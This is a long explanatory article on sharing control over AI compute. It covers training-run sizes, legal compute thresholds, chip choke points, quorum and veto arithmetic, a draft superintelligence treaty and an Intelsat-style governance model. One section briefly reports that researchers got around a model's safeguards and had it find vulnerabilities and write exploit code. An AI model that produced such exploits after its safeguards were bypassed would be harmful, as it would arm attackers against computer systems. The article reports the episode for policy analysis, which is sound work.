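# Sharing control over AI compute: distributed enforcement, multilateral quorums and who can veto larger training runs

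## How control over AI chips becomes control over AI development

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. Almost all of it comes from specialised chips housed by the thousand in large data centres, so whoever can withhold those chips or switch them off can decide whether a large new model gets built. One government could hold that power alone, or several could share it with inspectors and the companies that operate data centres. Some of the enforcement could also be built into the chips, which engineers can design to stop working when a permission expires. No group of governments publicly shares control in this way today, so the evidence on such schemes comes from proposals, calculations and the looser controls that already exist.

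### Training runs and how to measure them

Most current AI models are neural networks, which use very large sets of numbers, called weights, to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. The weights start out more or less random. During a training run, many chips together process a huge body of text, images or other data, adjusting the weights slightly after each batch so that the model predicts the data better. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes runs that use hundreds or thousands of chips for weeks or months. Projects have grown since then. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, the most advanced models need tens to hundreds of thousands of chips.

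The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it takes. One addition or multiplication counts as one FLOP, short for floating-point operation. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, such as 10²⁵, which is a one followed by 25 zeros.

There are two common ways to work out the total, one starting from the model and the other from the hardware. As a rule of thumb, training a model takes about six operations per weight for every token, a token being a fragment of text roughly the length of a short word. *My picture of the present in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sketches a model with 1.2 trillion weights in use at a time and 120 tokens of training data for each of them, or 144 trillion tokens in total. Six times 1.2 trillion times 144 trillion is about 10²⁷ FLOP. The hardware method multiplies the speed of the chips by the time they run. A data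 centre that performs 10²⁰ operations a second reaches 10²⁶ in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days (longer in practice, because chips rarely keep up their rated speed). The hardware method matters more for control, since the operator of a data centre can apply it without seeing the customer's code or data.

The figures for actual models are mostly outside estimates. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, puts OpenAI's GPT-4 at 2.1×10²⁵ FLOP and xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6×10²⁶, about 22 times as much. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of is Grok 4's, at roughly 5×10²⁶ FLOP, though there may well be larger ones. The LessWrong post suggests that Anthropic's Mythos is plausibly among the first models big enough to make full use of 10²⁷ FLOP.

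Developers pay for larger training runs because these have tended to produce better models. Making AI more capable in this way is called capability scaling. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) summarises research on "scaling laws", which describe how a given design's prediction error falls smoothly as compute, data and model size increase. The relation is usually a power law, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by about the same proportion. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020.

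More training compute doesn't always produce more capable AI, though. Scaling laws predict the error on the training task, but a particular skill can still appear late or all at once. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that Grok 4 had more data in its main training phase than any earlier model, and that reviewers did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals. Better algorithms can also substitute for extra chips. A limit on compute blocks the most reliable way to make AI more capable but leaves some other ways open.

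Governments have written compute thresholds into law, so that some rules apply only above a certain training size. Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. This brings extra duties, such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents. In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. A new order revoked Biden's in January 2025 (Ansari, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). Some US rule-making has since moved to the states. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

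Fixed compute thresholds become outdated quickly. In February 2024, Sastry and colleagues wrote that no publicly known model had reached 10²⁶ operations. Grok-3 passed that threshold about a year later, and by mid-2025 Epoch AI had counted 33 models at or above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the largest runs become ten times larger in about 17 months.

### Why chips and not data or algorithms

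A regulator could in principle restrict data and algorithms, which developers need as well as compute, but both are hard to control because they are information. Once someone has published a dataset or a training method, anyone can easily copy it, and taking down the original doesn't remove the copies. Sastry and colleagues give the example of the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

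An AI chip is a physical object, so whoever has it can unplug it. It can do only so much work in an hour, and while one customer is using it, another cannot. Each chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, so 100,000 of them need about 100 megawatts, not counting cooling. A site like that is hard to hide, although Sastry and colleagues concede that an owner might put one underground or inside another industrial plant.

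AI chips can also be counted. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest designers had shipped about 20 million of them by late 2025. It uses customs and production data to estimate where the chips are, and its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) added estimates of which developers use them. A government with the right to inspect should be able to track chips more fully than a nonprofit like Epoch AI can from outside.

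The supply chain for AI chips also depends on very few firms. TSMC fabricates nearly all leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. Three companies make most of the fast memory that goes into them. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on the silicon. Each of these firms is subject to at least one government, so a handful of states can restrict everyone else's supply. Ownership of the finished chips is concentrated too. Epoch AI found that five American companies held around 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

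The chips used in a training run do not reveal the model's purpose. Shavit points out that training a model for medicine can take the same hardware as training one for crime. The difference lies in the code and the data. Control over chips is therefore good at catching large training runs, but telling a dangerous one from a harmless one takes further evidence, and small dangerous models may escape chip controls altogether.

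### Four points at which to stop a run

The earliest chance to stop a training run is when a buyer orders chips, before anyone has planned the run. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Controls on chip supply restrict buyers regardless of what they want to train, and do nothing about chips already delivered. Smugglers also evade them. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought computing power equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million of Nvidia's H100 chips into China. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in the country.

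Once the chips are in place, a government can still require approval before training starts. Shavit includes approval rules among those that monitoring could support, with conditions such as better protection against theft or more access for auditors. Refusing approval at this point avoids wasting resources on a half-finished run. But the decision depends on a run size declared in advance, which a developer may understate. Ansari describes a related problem in which a customer splits the work among several cloud companies, so that none of them sees the total.

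Large training runs take so long that an authority has a separate chance to stop them after they start. Epoch AI estimates that longer training accounts for about a third of the growth in scale since 2018. An authority that monitors a run in progress can act on the computation already done, which is more reliable than a forecast. It could order the operator to stop, or the chips could enforce the limit automatically. Ansari describes a design in which small circuits on the chip hold a usage allowance that shrinks with every authorised computation. Such metering is not ready for use, and Ansari classes it as still needing research and development.

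The last point of control is the model's release. Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission, the EU's executive, may ask a company to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. By then the weights exist, and Shavit warns that anyone who gets hold of them can copy them undetectably. Running one copy takes perhaps a few dozen chips, while training took thousands. A recall takes the model off the market, but it does not retrieve stolen copies, and the developer could still use the model in-house. Power over chips therefore matters most during training, after which a government needs power over the company or whoever has the weights.

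### Three powers that different bodies can hold

Stopping a training run involves setting a rule, establishing that a developer has broken it, and acting on that finding. These powers can be divided, as with speeding, where a council sets the limit, a camera records the car and a court imposes the fine. A compute-control authority is a body that can decide which large uses of AI chips may go ahead and can get its decisions enforced. It may hold all three powers itself or depend on others for some of them.

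The EU shows how uneven the division can be. Its legislators wrote the 10²⁵ threshold into the AI Act and gave the Commission the job of amending it, which in practice includes the option of leaving it unchanged. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the Commission's own research centre, recommended raising the threshold to 10²⁶, according to Ansari. But Bertuzzi reported in April that the Commission had not committed to any update, though experts and EU governments had urged one (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026).

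The Commission has broad legal powers to establish a breach, but its small staff and reliance on developers for information could weaken enforcement. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and impose fines, as Gao (2026) explained in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* for the Chinese outlet Yicai. Independent experts may also carry out evaluations on behalf of the AI Office, the Commission's AI unit, under a recital of the Act reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's page *Article 94*. The evaluation unit has 36 people, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The compute figures come from the developers, and Ansari finds that neither the EU, the United States nor Britain has an independent technical way to check them. Gao reports that when two OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, a leading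 member of the European Parliament complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post.

### Four ways of dividing control

Proposals for sharing control over compute mix four arrangements. The labels used for them here are descriptive rather than settled legal terms, so a statute or contract may use other words or give these words different meanings.

An enforcement node is any agency, company, facility or device that can itself detect, stop or refuse a use of compute. For example, a cloud company is an enforcement node because it can cut off a customer, much as a pharmacist can refuse to fill a doubtful prescription.

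A quorum is a rule that a decision takes effect once k out of n named parties agree. For example, a club's bank account might require any two of three signatures (k = 2, n = 3).

A jurisdictional overlay exists where several governments have legal or practical power over the same compute. Similarly, when someone drives a rented car across a border, the local police can stop the car, and a court back home can order the rental firm to recall it.

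A sovereign compute zone is a site or network of data centres intended to be subject only to one chosen government's law. It may not achieve this. Sastry and colleagues observe that "sovereign" sometimes refers only to where the capacity is and sometimes also to who owns it, and a data centre can easily meet one of these criteria but not the other.

One building can have all four at once. Suppose country A builds a data centre on its own soil for its own researchers and ministries, intending it to be a sovereign compute zone governed by A's law. The 100,000 chips come from a company in country B, however, and B's export law attaches conditions to them even after delivery, so there is an overlay with or without A's agreement. The operator can refuse a job, the electricity company can cut the supply, and the chips stop working unless the company in B renews their permission every 30 days. The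 operator, the electricity company, the chip company and the chips are all enforcement nodes. A and B have also agreed with an international inspectorate that any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP needs the consent of two of the three, which is a quorum.

A developer now applies for a run of 3×10²⁶ FLOP, which will take nearly 35 days at 10²⁰ operations a second. A and the inspectorate agree, B refuses, and the run begins on the day the chips receive a new permission. Ten days later, B orders its chip company not to renew it. The chips stop when that permission expires on day 30, with almost five days of training left.

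A and the inspectorate had outvoted B under the quorum rule, but B still stopped the run because every chip depended on one company that followed B's orders. If the renewal itself had required signatures from any two of the three parties, with no separate role for the company, A and the inspectorate could have signed it and the run would have finished.

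## The single authority: existing United States controls and proposed international bodies

The simplest arrangement gives one body all the powers needed to stop a large training run. No government or agency has that much control over AI compute today. The nearest real case was in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department forced the AI company Anthropic to take its two most advanced models offline within hours. A 2025 draft treaty goes much further and would have an international authority ban the largest training runs everywhere.

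### How one letter shut off two models

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations that defend computer systems. Amazon researchers then got around Fable 5's safeguards. They had the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

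Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a Commerce Department letter, received on 12 June, that ordered the company to suspend access to two models for all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody. It complained that the letter gave no specifics about the security concern.

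On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted all the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and both models were available again on 1 July. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that, by its own figures, blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless requests. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models and quicker warnings about ways to bypass their safeguards.

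The department acted under export control law. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies it as an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice telling one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) lists two legal grounds. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22 of the export regulations allows the department to require a licence for particular exports. The Harvard essay describes the second ground as an odd choice because the section concerns military intelligence in specified countries, including Russia and China, while the order covered foreigners from all countries.

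It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. The user sends text and gets text back, and the weights never leave Anthropic's servers. Export rules treat the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, but the department had earlier held that potential access alone is not a release. The department might argue that foreign users can train an imitation of the model on the model's replies. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the legal framework at least plausible on its face, but noted that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to bring remote access under export law, which would hardly have been necessary if the law clearly covered it. A legal technology company sued on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later.

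The order affected who could use the models after release. It came too late to affect their training, and it didn't switch off any chips. Anthropic kept the weights, and the order didn't stop its American staff from working with them. The case is only indirect evidence about control over compute, but Rozenshtein notes that the department had previously used the same legal tool, "is informed" letters, to block sales of advanced chips to China. One office can thus intervene before a foreign developer gets its chips and after an American developer has finished a model, but neither use of the letters gives it a general power to approve training runs.

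### A draft treaty with two governments in charge

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a body that would have that power. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superintelligence (AI far better than people at all mental tasks) as a threat to human survival. Their draft agreement would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

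The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold for extra duties. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is about 500 times the draft's limit. Further training of existing models may use at most 10²³ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs are unrestricted.

To make the limits enforceable, member states would have 120 days to gather their AI chips into declared sites open to inspectors. This would apply to any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. Scher and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 16 would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with an undeclared cluster that size could therefore break the approval rule fairly easily but would struggle to reach the ban's threshold.

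An Executive Council governs the whole arrangement, and its only initial members are the United States and China. Below it is a technical body under a Director-General, whom the Council appoints for four years and can recall. The Council decides by consensus, and each member can veto what the technical body does. The effect of a disagreement depends on the kind of decision:

| Decision | Who makes it | If the United States and China disagree |
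|---|---|---|
| Start a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Inspectors from both countries, in writing | The run does not start |
| Exempt a safe use from the ban above 10²⁴ FLOP | Technical body, subject to either country's veto | The ban applies |
| Pause a run already under way | Technical body, subject to either country's veto | The run continues |
| Change a threshold in an emergency | Director-General, for 30 days | The old threshold returns |
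| Inspect a suspected secret site | Both countries | No inspection |
| Sell chipmaking equipment to another member | Both countries | No sale |

So this "single" authority is a quorum of two out of two, and either government can block a decision by itself. If they disagree, new runs can't start, which suits a treaty meant to stop AI from advancing, but a worrying run can also continue and an emergency limit can lapse. The inspection rule seems to me the weakest part of the draft, because the United States or China could refuse an inspection of a suspected site on its own soil.

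Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by letting both countries gather their own intelligence and requiring the technical body to share everything it learns with both.

Other states have far less say. Suppose a Brazilian university wanted to train a medical model with 5×10²² FLOP. It would have to show its code and data to the technical body, and American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run. Brazil would have no vote on American or Chinese runs, although the Council could invite it to join a discussion. Scher and colleagues defend this as reflecting who leads in AI, and they would allow the Council to grow.

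They also plan for a member leaving and try to limit what it could take with it. They particularly fear that a country will join, build up a chip industry with the other members' help and then withdraw, so sales of chipmaking equipment need the consent of both Council members, while sales of finished chips between members normally go through. The Council may also cap the number of AI chips made each year, so that no member can stockpile them for a quick start after leaving.

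### The case for a single authority

Supporters of a single authority can argue that it gives everyone the same rule, acts faster than a committee, and leaves no lenient member for developers to move to. These hopes are reasonable, but they apply differently to existing United States controls and proposed international bodies.

A common rule is valuable because it stops developers from shopping around for a lenient regulator. In June the United States had a single authority but hardly any common rule. The order named two models from one company, and Rozenshtein wrote that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto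 Licensing System*. The go-ahead for a broad launch came in July.

President Trump's executive order of 2 June had called for a voluntary framework for such models. Just Security, a legal affairs site, pointed out that the order creates no compulsory licensing and cites no statute that would allow it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) nevertheless called the result an involuntary licensing regime in practice. The administration reportedly finished the framework in August but did not publish it, and in October Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed which models the framework covers as an unknown.

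The draft treaty does better here, because its thresholds are public numbers that bind every member. But the thresholds settle the outcome only for training runs below 10²² or above 10²⁴ FLOP. Between them, inspectors must check that a developer uses approved techniques, but the United States or China may also withhold approval, and the article on training doesn't limit the grounds. Two identical projects could therefore receive different decisions if one came from a country that Washington or Beijing disliked.

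The argument from speed is stronger. At 10²⁰ operations a second, the rate of the data centre in the earlier example, a run would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours. No committee of governments could meet in that time. The Commerce Department acted three days after the models' release, and Anthropic complied the same evening. This was fast partly because few people had to agree. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that there had been no review across government agencies and that none was required.

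But a quick decision can be poorly founded. Three days after the order, the administration and Anthropic still disagreed about basic facts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that the bypass made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026), a senior official also blamed the company's "recklessness". Anthropic maintained that the bypass had exposed only minor, known flaws. A second agency with a say in the decision might have settled these facts before the shutdown, but if Sacks was right, the delay would have left a dangerous tool online.

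Under the draft treaty, the Director-General could act just as fast, but any change would last only a month without confirmation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year. At that pace, a threshold would have to fall by about 9% a month to keep blocking the same models, so the Council would have time to act. A sudden breakthrough could require a faster response. According to the same research, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brought a 7.2-fold saving in compute. After another such jump, the Director-General could immediately cut the limit from 10²⁴ to about 1.4×10²³ FLOP. If either country then refused to confirm the cut, the old limit would return on day 31 and allow models that would have needed 7.2×10²⁴ FLOP before the breakthrough. The draft tries to avoid this by also restricting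 research on algorithms.

Another problem is a lenient member, or a country that never joins. Scher and colleagues think a pause by the United States alone might gain around six months before a Chinese company caught up. If China paused too but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, they would expect the next competitor to catch up in perhaps a couple of years. They therefore insist on a worldwide ban.

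Events in June fit this worry, at least on Anthropic's evidence. Every model the company tested could reproduce the code from the Amazon report, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, which an order to an American company did not restrict. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), a commentary for Foreign Policy In Focus, concludes that the restriction was hard to sustain while similar abilities were available elsewhere. Anthropic had also fixed the reported problem by the time the government relented, so either reason could explain the reversal.

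An international body would close this gap only if nearly everyone joined. The draft denies chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that stay out, which is a strong incentive to join while so few firms can make them. Scher and colleagues expect most states to follow if the United States and China lead. Their comparison with nuclear weapons is less encouraging, because India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built the bomb, and North Korea signed but later left. Scher and colleagues believe that a single superintelligence anywhere could be fatal, so by their own standard their agreement could not survive a few failures the way the nuclear treaty could.

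### Abuse, capture and a single point of failure

A government that can stop dangerous models can also use that power to punish a company. When the June order arrived, Anthropic was already in court with the Defense Department, which had tried to label it a "supply chain risk". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the new controls. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, imagines worse abuses, such as a president secretly giving one political party early access to a new model before an election, or holding back a company's model to help a competitor that the president's family had invested in.

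None of this proves that the June order was an act of revenge, and the think tank accepts that it may have been legitimate, but outsiders had little evidence to judge by. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote afterwards that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). That could mean better protection against hackers, but the term is vague enough to cover many other things.

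Few of the critics want to abolish the power. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law. The Center for American Progress would give the president a temporary power to restrict models, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. These checks would leave one authority in charge but make its mistakes easier to find and reverse.

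The draft treaty has no parliament above it, so Scher and colleagues answer the charge of authoritarianism differently. They admit that governments could misuse central chip sites and the tracking of researchers. But they argue that without a treaty, a private company would probably build superintelligence, and perhaps one to ten people would control it. This is a serious argument if superintelligence is close and its makers can control it. But they are comparing the treaty with an unrestrained race, which doesn't show that two governments should hold the power instead of ten. They even list "multilateral controls" among the safeguards against abuse, which is an argument for dividing power further.

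A less visible danger is capture, in which an authority comes to serve those it is meant to control. Since June, Anthropic has been drafting a scale for the severity of safeguard failures with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which it hopes will inform rules for the whole industry. It has also promised staff and computing power for the government's tests. The government needs that expertise, but it could end up judging AI companies by standards they wrote and on computers they supplied. Under the draft treaty, the two governments on the Council are more likely to capture the authority. They pay for the technical body and can dismiss its head. If both wanted to exempt themselves from the ban, no other member would have a vote to stop them. The draft relies on the two governments watching each other, which works as long as they remain rivals.

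Finally, a single authority can make everything depend on one decision. The loss of the two models weakened the cyber defences of American allies, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), though those allies had no say in the order. Rozenshtein adds that a ban on foreign staff could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. An authority can also fail by doing nothing, and if it overlooks a developer, nobody else can stop that developer. Scher and colleagues guard against oversights by having the technical body, the United States and China all look for violations. They don't provide a comparable backup for the decision to act, which still needs both governments in the most important cases.

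### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

Scher and colleagues conceded in 2025 that their treaty lacked political will, and suggested starting with smaller steps to build trust. Governments are still at about that stage. On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*.

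Two weeks earlier, six countries and ten companies had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories, which included France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic, promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, the text contains no deadlines or common risk limits. Neither the United States nor China signed it.

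## Who holds a veto, and how to calculate it

Under the 2025 draft treaty, China could veto both an American training run and an inspection of a suspected site in China. The first veto slows AI development, while the second may let it continue in secret, so a list of veto holders is of little use unless it also states what each veto blocks.

A party holds a veto over capability scaling if it can keep training runs below some size even when every other party wants to exceed it. Any claim that a party has such a veto should specify the size, whose runs it covers and how long it lasts. A cloud company that turns a customer away has no veto if the customer can rent chips elsewhere. A government that can delay a run by two months has a two-month veto. The opposite power is a veto over restrictions, which lets one party stop the others from imposing any limit on training.

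### Four kinds of veto

A formal veto is a vote, like the one the American and Chinese inspectors each have on mid-sized training runs under the draft treaty. It works only as long as developers and governments respect the result.

A technical veto depends less on people obeying it, because the chips do not work without a valid signature. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe a security processor that could enforce such rules on AI chips. They warn that a deliberate flaw in the processor might let one bloc unexpectedly restrict another's chips. That bloc would then hold a technical veto that nobody had agreed to.

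A country exercises a supply veto by withholding chips or the machines that make them. A data centre that already has enough chips to perform 10²⁰ operations a second could still finish a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about 116 days, but a run of 10²⁸ FLOP would take more than three years. A supply veto therefore slows large runs more than it prevents them, and the country has to use it long before the run it is worried about.

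A state exercises a coercive veto by threatening to sabotage another state's training run, or bomb the data centre, if the run goes ahead. No treaty has to grant this power, and the target may not know exactly what would trigger an attack.

A party can hold some of these vetoes but not others. In the earlier example of the shared data centre, country B had a technical veto but no formal one. Voting arithmetic can show who holds a formal veto, and also who holds a technical one if the chips count signatures correctly.

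### How many refusals block a decision

Suppose n parties vote and a decision needs k votes in favour. If b parties refuse, only n − b can vote in favour, so the decision fails when n − b is less than k, that is, when b is greater than n − k. The smallest group that can block a decision therefore has n − k + 1 parties.

With five governments and a quorum of three, three refusals block a decision. With a quorum of four, two refusals are enough. A single government can veto a decision only if all five must agree.

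The number of governments needed to pass a decision and the number needed to block it always add up to n + 1, which is six here, so no choice of k makes both passing and blocking harder. Raising the quorum from three to four, for example, means that forcing through a reckless decision takes one more government, but obstructing a sensible one takes one fewer.

### What happens if nobody agrees

The same quorum can restrain AI development or protect it, depending on the default. Suppose five governments each approve all training runs up to a limit and oppose all larger ones, and their limits are 10²⁴, 10²⁵, 10²⁶, 10²⁷ and 10²⁸ FLOP.

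If a run needs permission from k governments, it goes ahead only when at least k of them have limits at or above its size, so the effective cap is the k-th highest limit. If runs can start unless k governments vote to stop them, the effective cap is the k-th lowest limit.

| Votes needed (k) | Cap if runs need k approvals | Cap if a ban needs k votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10²⁸ | 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ |
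| 3 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 4 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ |
| 5 | 10²⁴ | 10²⁸ |

Unanimity therefore lets the strictest government set the limit when runs need permission, and the most permissive one set it when restrictions need agreement. In this example the two limits differ by a factor of 10,000. A run the size of Grok 4, at roughly 5×10²⁶ FLOP, could go ahead if two approvals were required but not if three were. If governments instead had to vote to ban a run, three could stop this one, but it could go ahead if a ban required four votes.

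No worldwide rule requires developers to ask permission today, so international talks start from a default in which training runs are allowed. If every major power must accept a restriction, it will be about as strict as the least willing of them allows.

Governments that don't vote strengthen the default as well. If a run needs three approvals and the government with the highest limit can't vote because of a domestic crisis, the third-highest limit among the other four is 10²⁵, so the cap falls tenfold. If a ban needs three votes instead and the strictest government is absent, the third-lowest remaining limit is 10²⁷, so the cap rises tenfold. Counting silence as consent after a deadline would reverse the first effect.

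The calculation assumes that governments care only about the size of a run, but they also care about who is doing it. China might tolerate a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in Shanghai and object to one of 10²⁵ in Texas, and the United States might do the reverse. The method still works, but each developer's cap then needs its own list of limits, and two developers under the same treaty can end up with very different caps.

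### When some votes count for more

Powerful states rarely accept one vote each. Suppose the five governments have 4, 4, 2, 1 and 1 votes, twelve in total. The number of votes needed to approve a training run is called the quota, and a government has a veto if the others can't reach the quota without it. At a quota of 8, nobody has a veto, because the others still have 8 votes if one of the large members refuses. At a quota of 9, those 8 votes aren't enough, so each of the two large members has a veto.

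The same blocking formula works with votes in place of parties. At a quota of 8, blocking a run takes 12 − 8 + 1 = 5 votes, so a large member can do it with any one partner. At a quota of 9, it takes 4 votes, so a large member can block a run alone, and the three small members can block one together.

Raising the quota by one vote can reduce the size of the largest run that gets approved. Suppose one large member accepts runs up to 10²⁸ FLOP and the other only up to 10²⁴. The small member with 2 votes accepts up to 10²⁷, and the other two small members accept up to 10²⁶ and 10²⁵. At a quota of 8, the first large member and the three small ones can approve runs up to 10²⁵ FLOP without the other large member. At a quota of 9, they need its votes, so the cap drops to 10²⁴ FLOP.

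A member either holds a veto or does not, so political scientists also use indices to measure lesser degrees of power. Lionel Penrose devised one of the best known in 1946, though it is now named after John Banzhaf. To calculate it, analysts list every combination of members with enough votes to win, then count how often each member is decisive, meaning that its departure would turn the win into a loss. A member's Banzhaf index is its count divided by the total for all members.

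At a quota of 8, ten of the 32 possible combinations win. Eight contain both large members, and each large member is decisive in seven of those. The eighth includes all five members and would still win if any one of them left. The other two each consist of one large member and all three small ones, with exactly 8 votes, so every member in them is decisive. Each large member therefore holds 7 + 1 = 8 of the 22 decisive positions, and each small member holds 2.

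| Quota | Winning combinations | Each member with 4 votes | Member with 2 votes | Each member with 1 vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 | 8/22 (36%) | 2/22 (9%) | 2/22 (9%) |
| 9 | 7 | 7/17 (41%) | 1/17 (6%) | 1/17 (6%) |
| 10 | 5 | 5/15 (33%) | 3/15 (20%) | 1/15 (7%) |

The member with 2 votes has no more power than those with 1 at a quota of 8 or 9. At 8, its votes affect the outcome only when all three small members side with one large member, and then all three are needed. At 9, the large members together need one more vote, which any small member can supply. The extra vote becomes useful at 10. A government that bargains for a second vote without checking the quota may gain nothing.

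The small members also lose influence when the winning total rises from 8 to 9, even though they gain a joint veto, because they can no longer outvote one large member by siding with the other. The Shapley–Shubik index measures how often each member would be the one to complete the winning total if members joined one at a time, across all possible orders. On this index, each small member falls from 10% to about 3%, and each large one rises from 35% to 45%.

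### The Intelsat proposal

Intelsat, the international satellite consortium, used weighted votes to share a strategically important technology. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recommends Intelsat's early years as a model for a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the best people at nearly all economically relevant mental work. The United States could have built a satellite network by itself but chose a shared one, largely to win influence in developing countries during the Cold War.

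The founding treaty, *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966), gave the American signatory 61 votes out of 100, Britain 8.4, and France and West Germany 6.1 each. Most decisions required a simple majority, so the Americans could make them alone. For fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets, large contracts and the type of satellite, the supporters needed at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member had. The United States therefore needed at least 12.5 votes from its partners, who couldn't pass anything without it.

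Among the other members, the Europeans, who negotiated as a bloc, had 30.5 votes, while Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5. At first, therefore, a united Europe could block an important decision even if everyone else was in favour. But if the committee had failed to decide within 60 days, the extra votes required for launches and certain budgets, contracts and satellite choices fell from 12.5 to 8.5. The Americans could then go ahead with the support of only Canada, Australia and Japan.

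If each group votes together, the Banzhaf index shows how the deadline changes each group's power. During the first 60 days, the United States and Europe have half the power each, and the other three countries have none. After that, the United States has three fifths, while Europe and the other three countries as a group have one fifth each, even though the three countries have less than a third of Europe's votes. Europe alone could therefore delay a decision on these questions but not block it.

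The treaty also protected the American position as more members joined. Newcomers could receive at most 17% of the votes, with everyone else's share shrinking in proportion, which left the United States with at least 50.6%. The permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 provided less protection. According to the text in JAXA's *Article IX*, no governor on the board could cast more than 40% of the votes. A substantive decision needed either four governors with two-thirds of the votes or all the governors except three, however few votes they had. A governor with 40% could block the first route alone but needed three allies to block the second, because it always takes four governors to block a quorum of n − 3.

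Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) draws on this history to propose a tentative plan in which the United States would have 52% of the shares. The eight other founders (Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) would have 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that follow the rules, and later investors could buy the remaining 23%, though companies would get no votes. Members would need the project's approval for any training run above 10²⁷ FLOP, about twice Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

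The plan doesn't list approval of training runs as a major decision, so approval would need only a simple majority. With 52% of the votes, the United States could approve or refuse any run, and its Banzhaf index would be 100%. The other founders would have no formal veto over larger runs. Enforcement is a major decision and needs two-thirds of the votes, so the United States could also block any penalty against itself.

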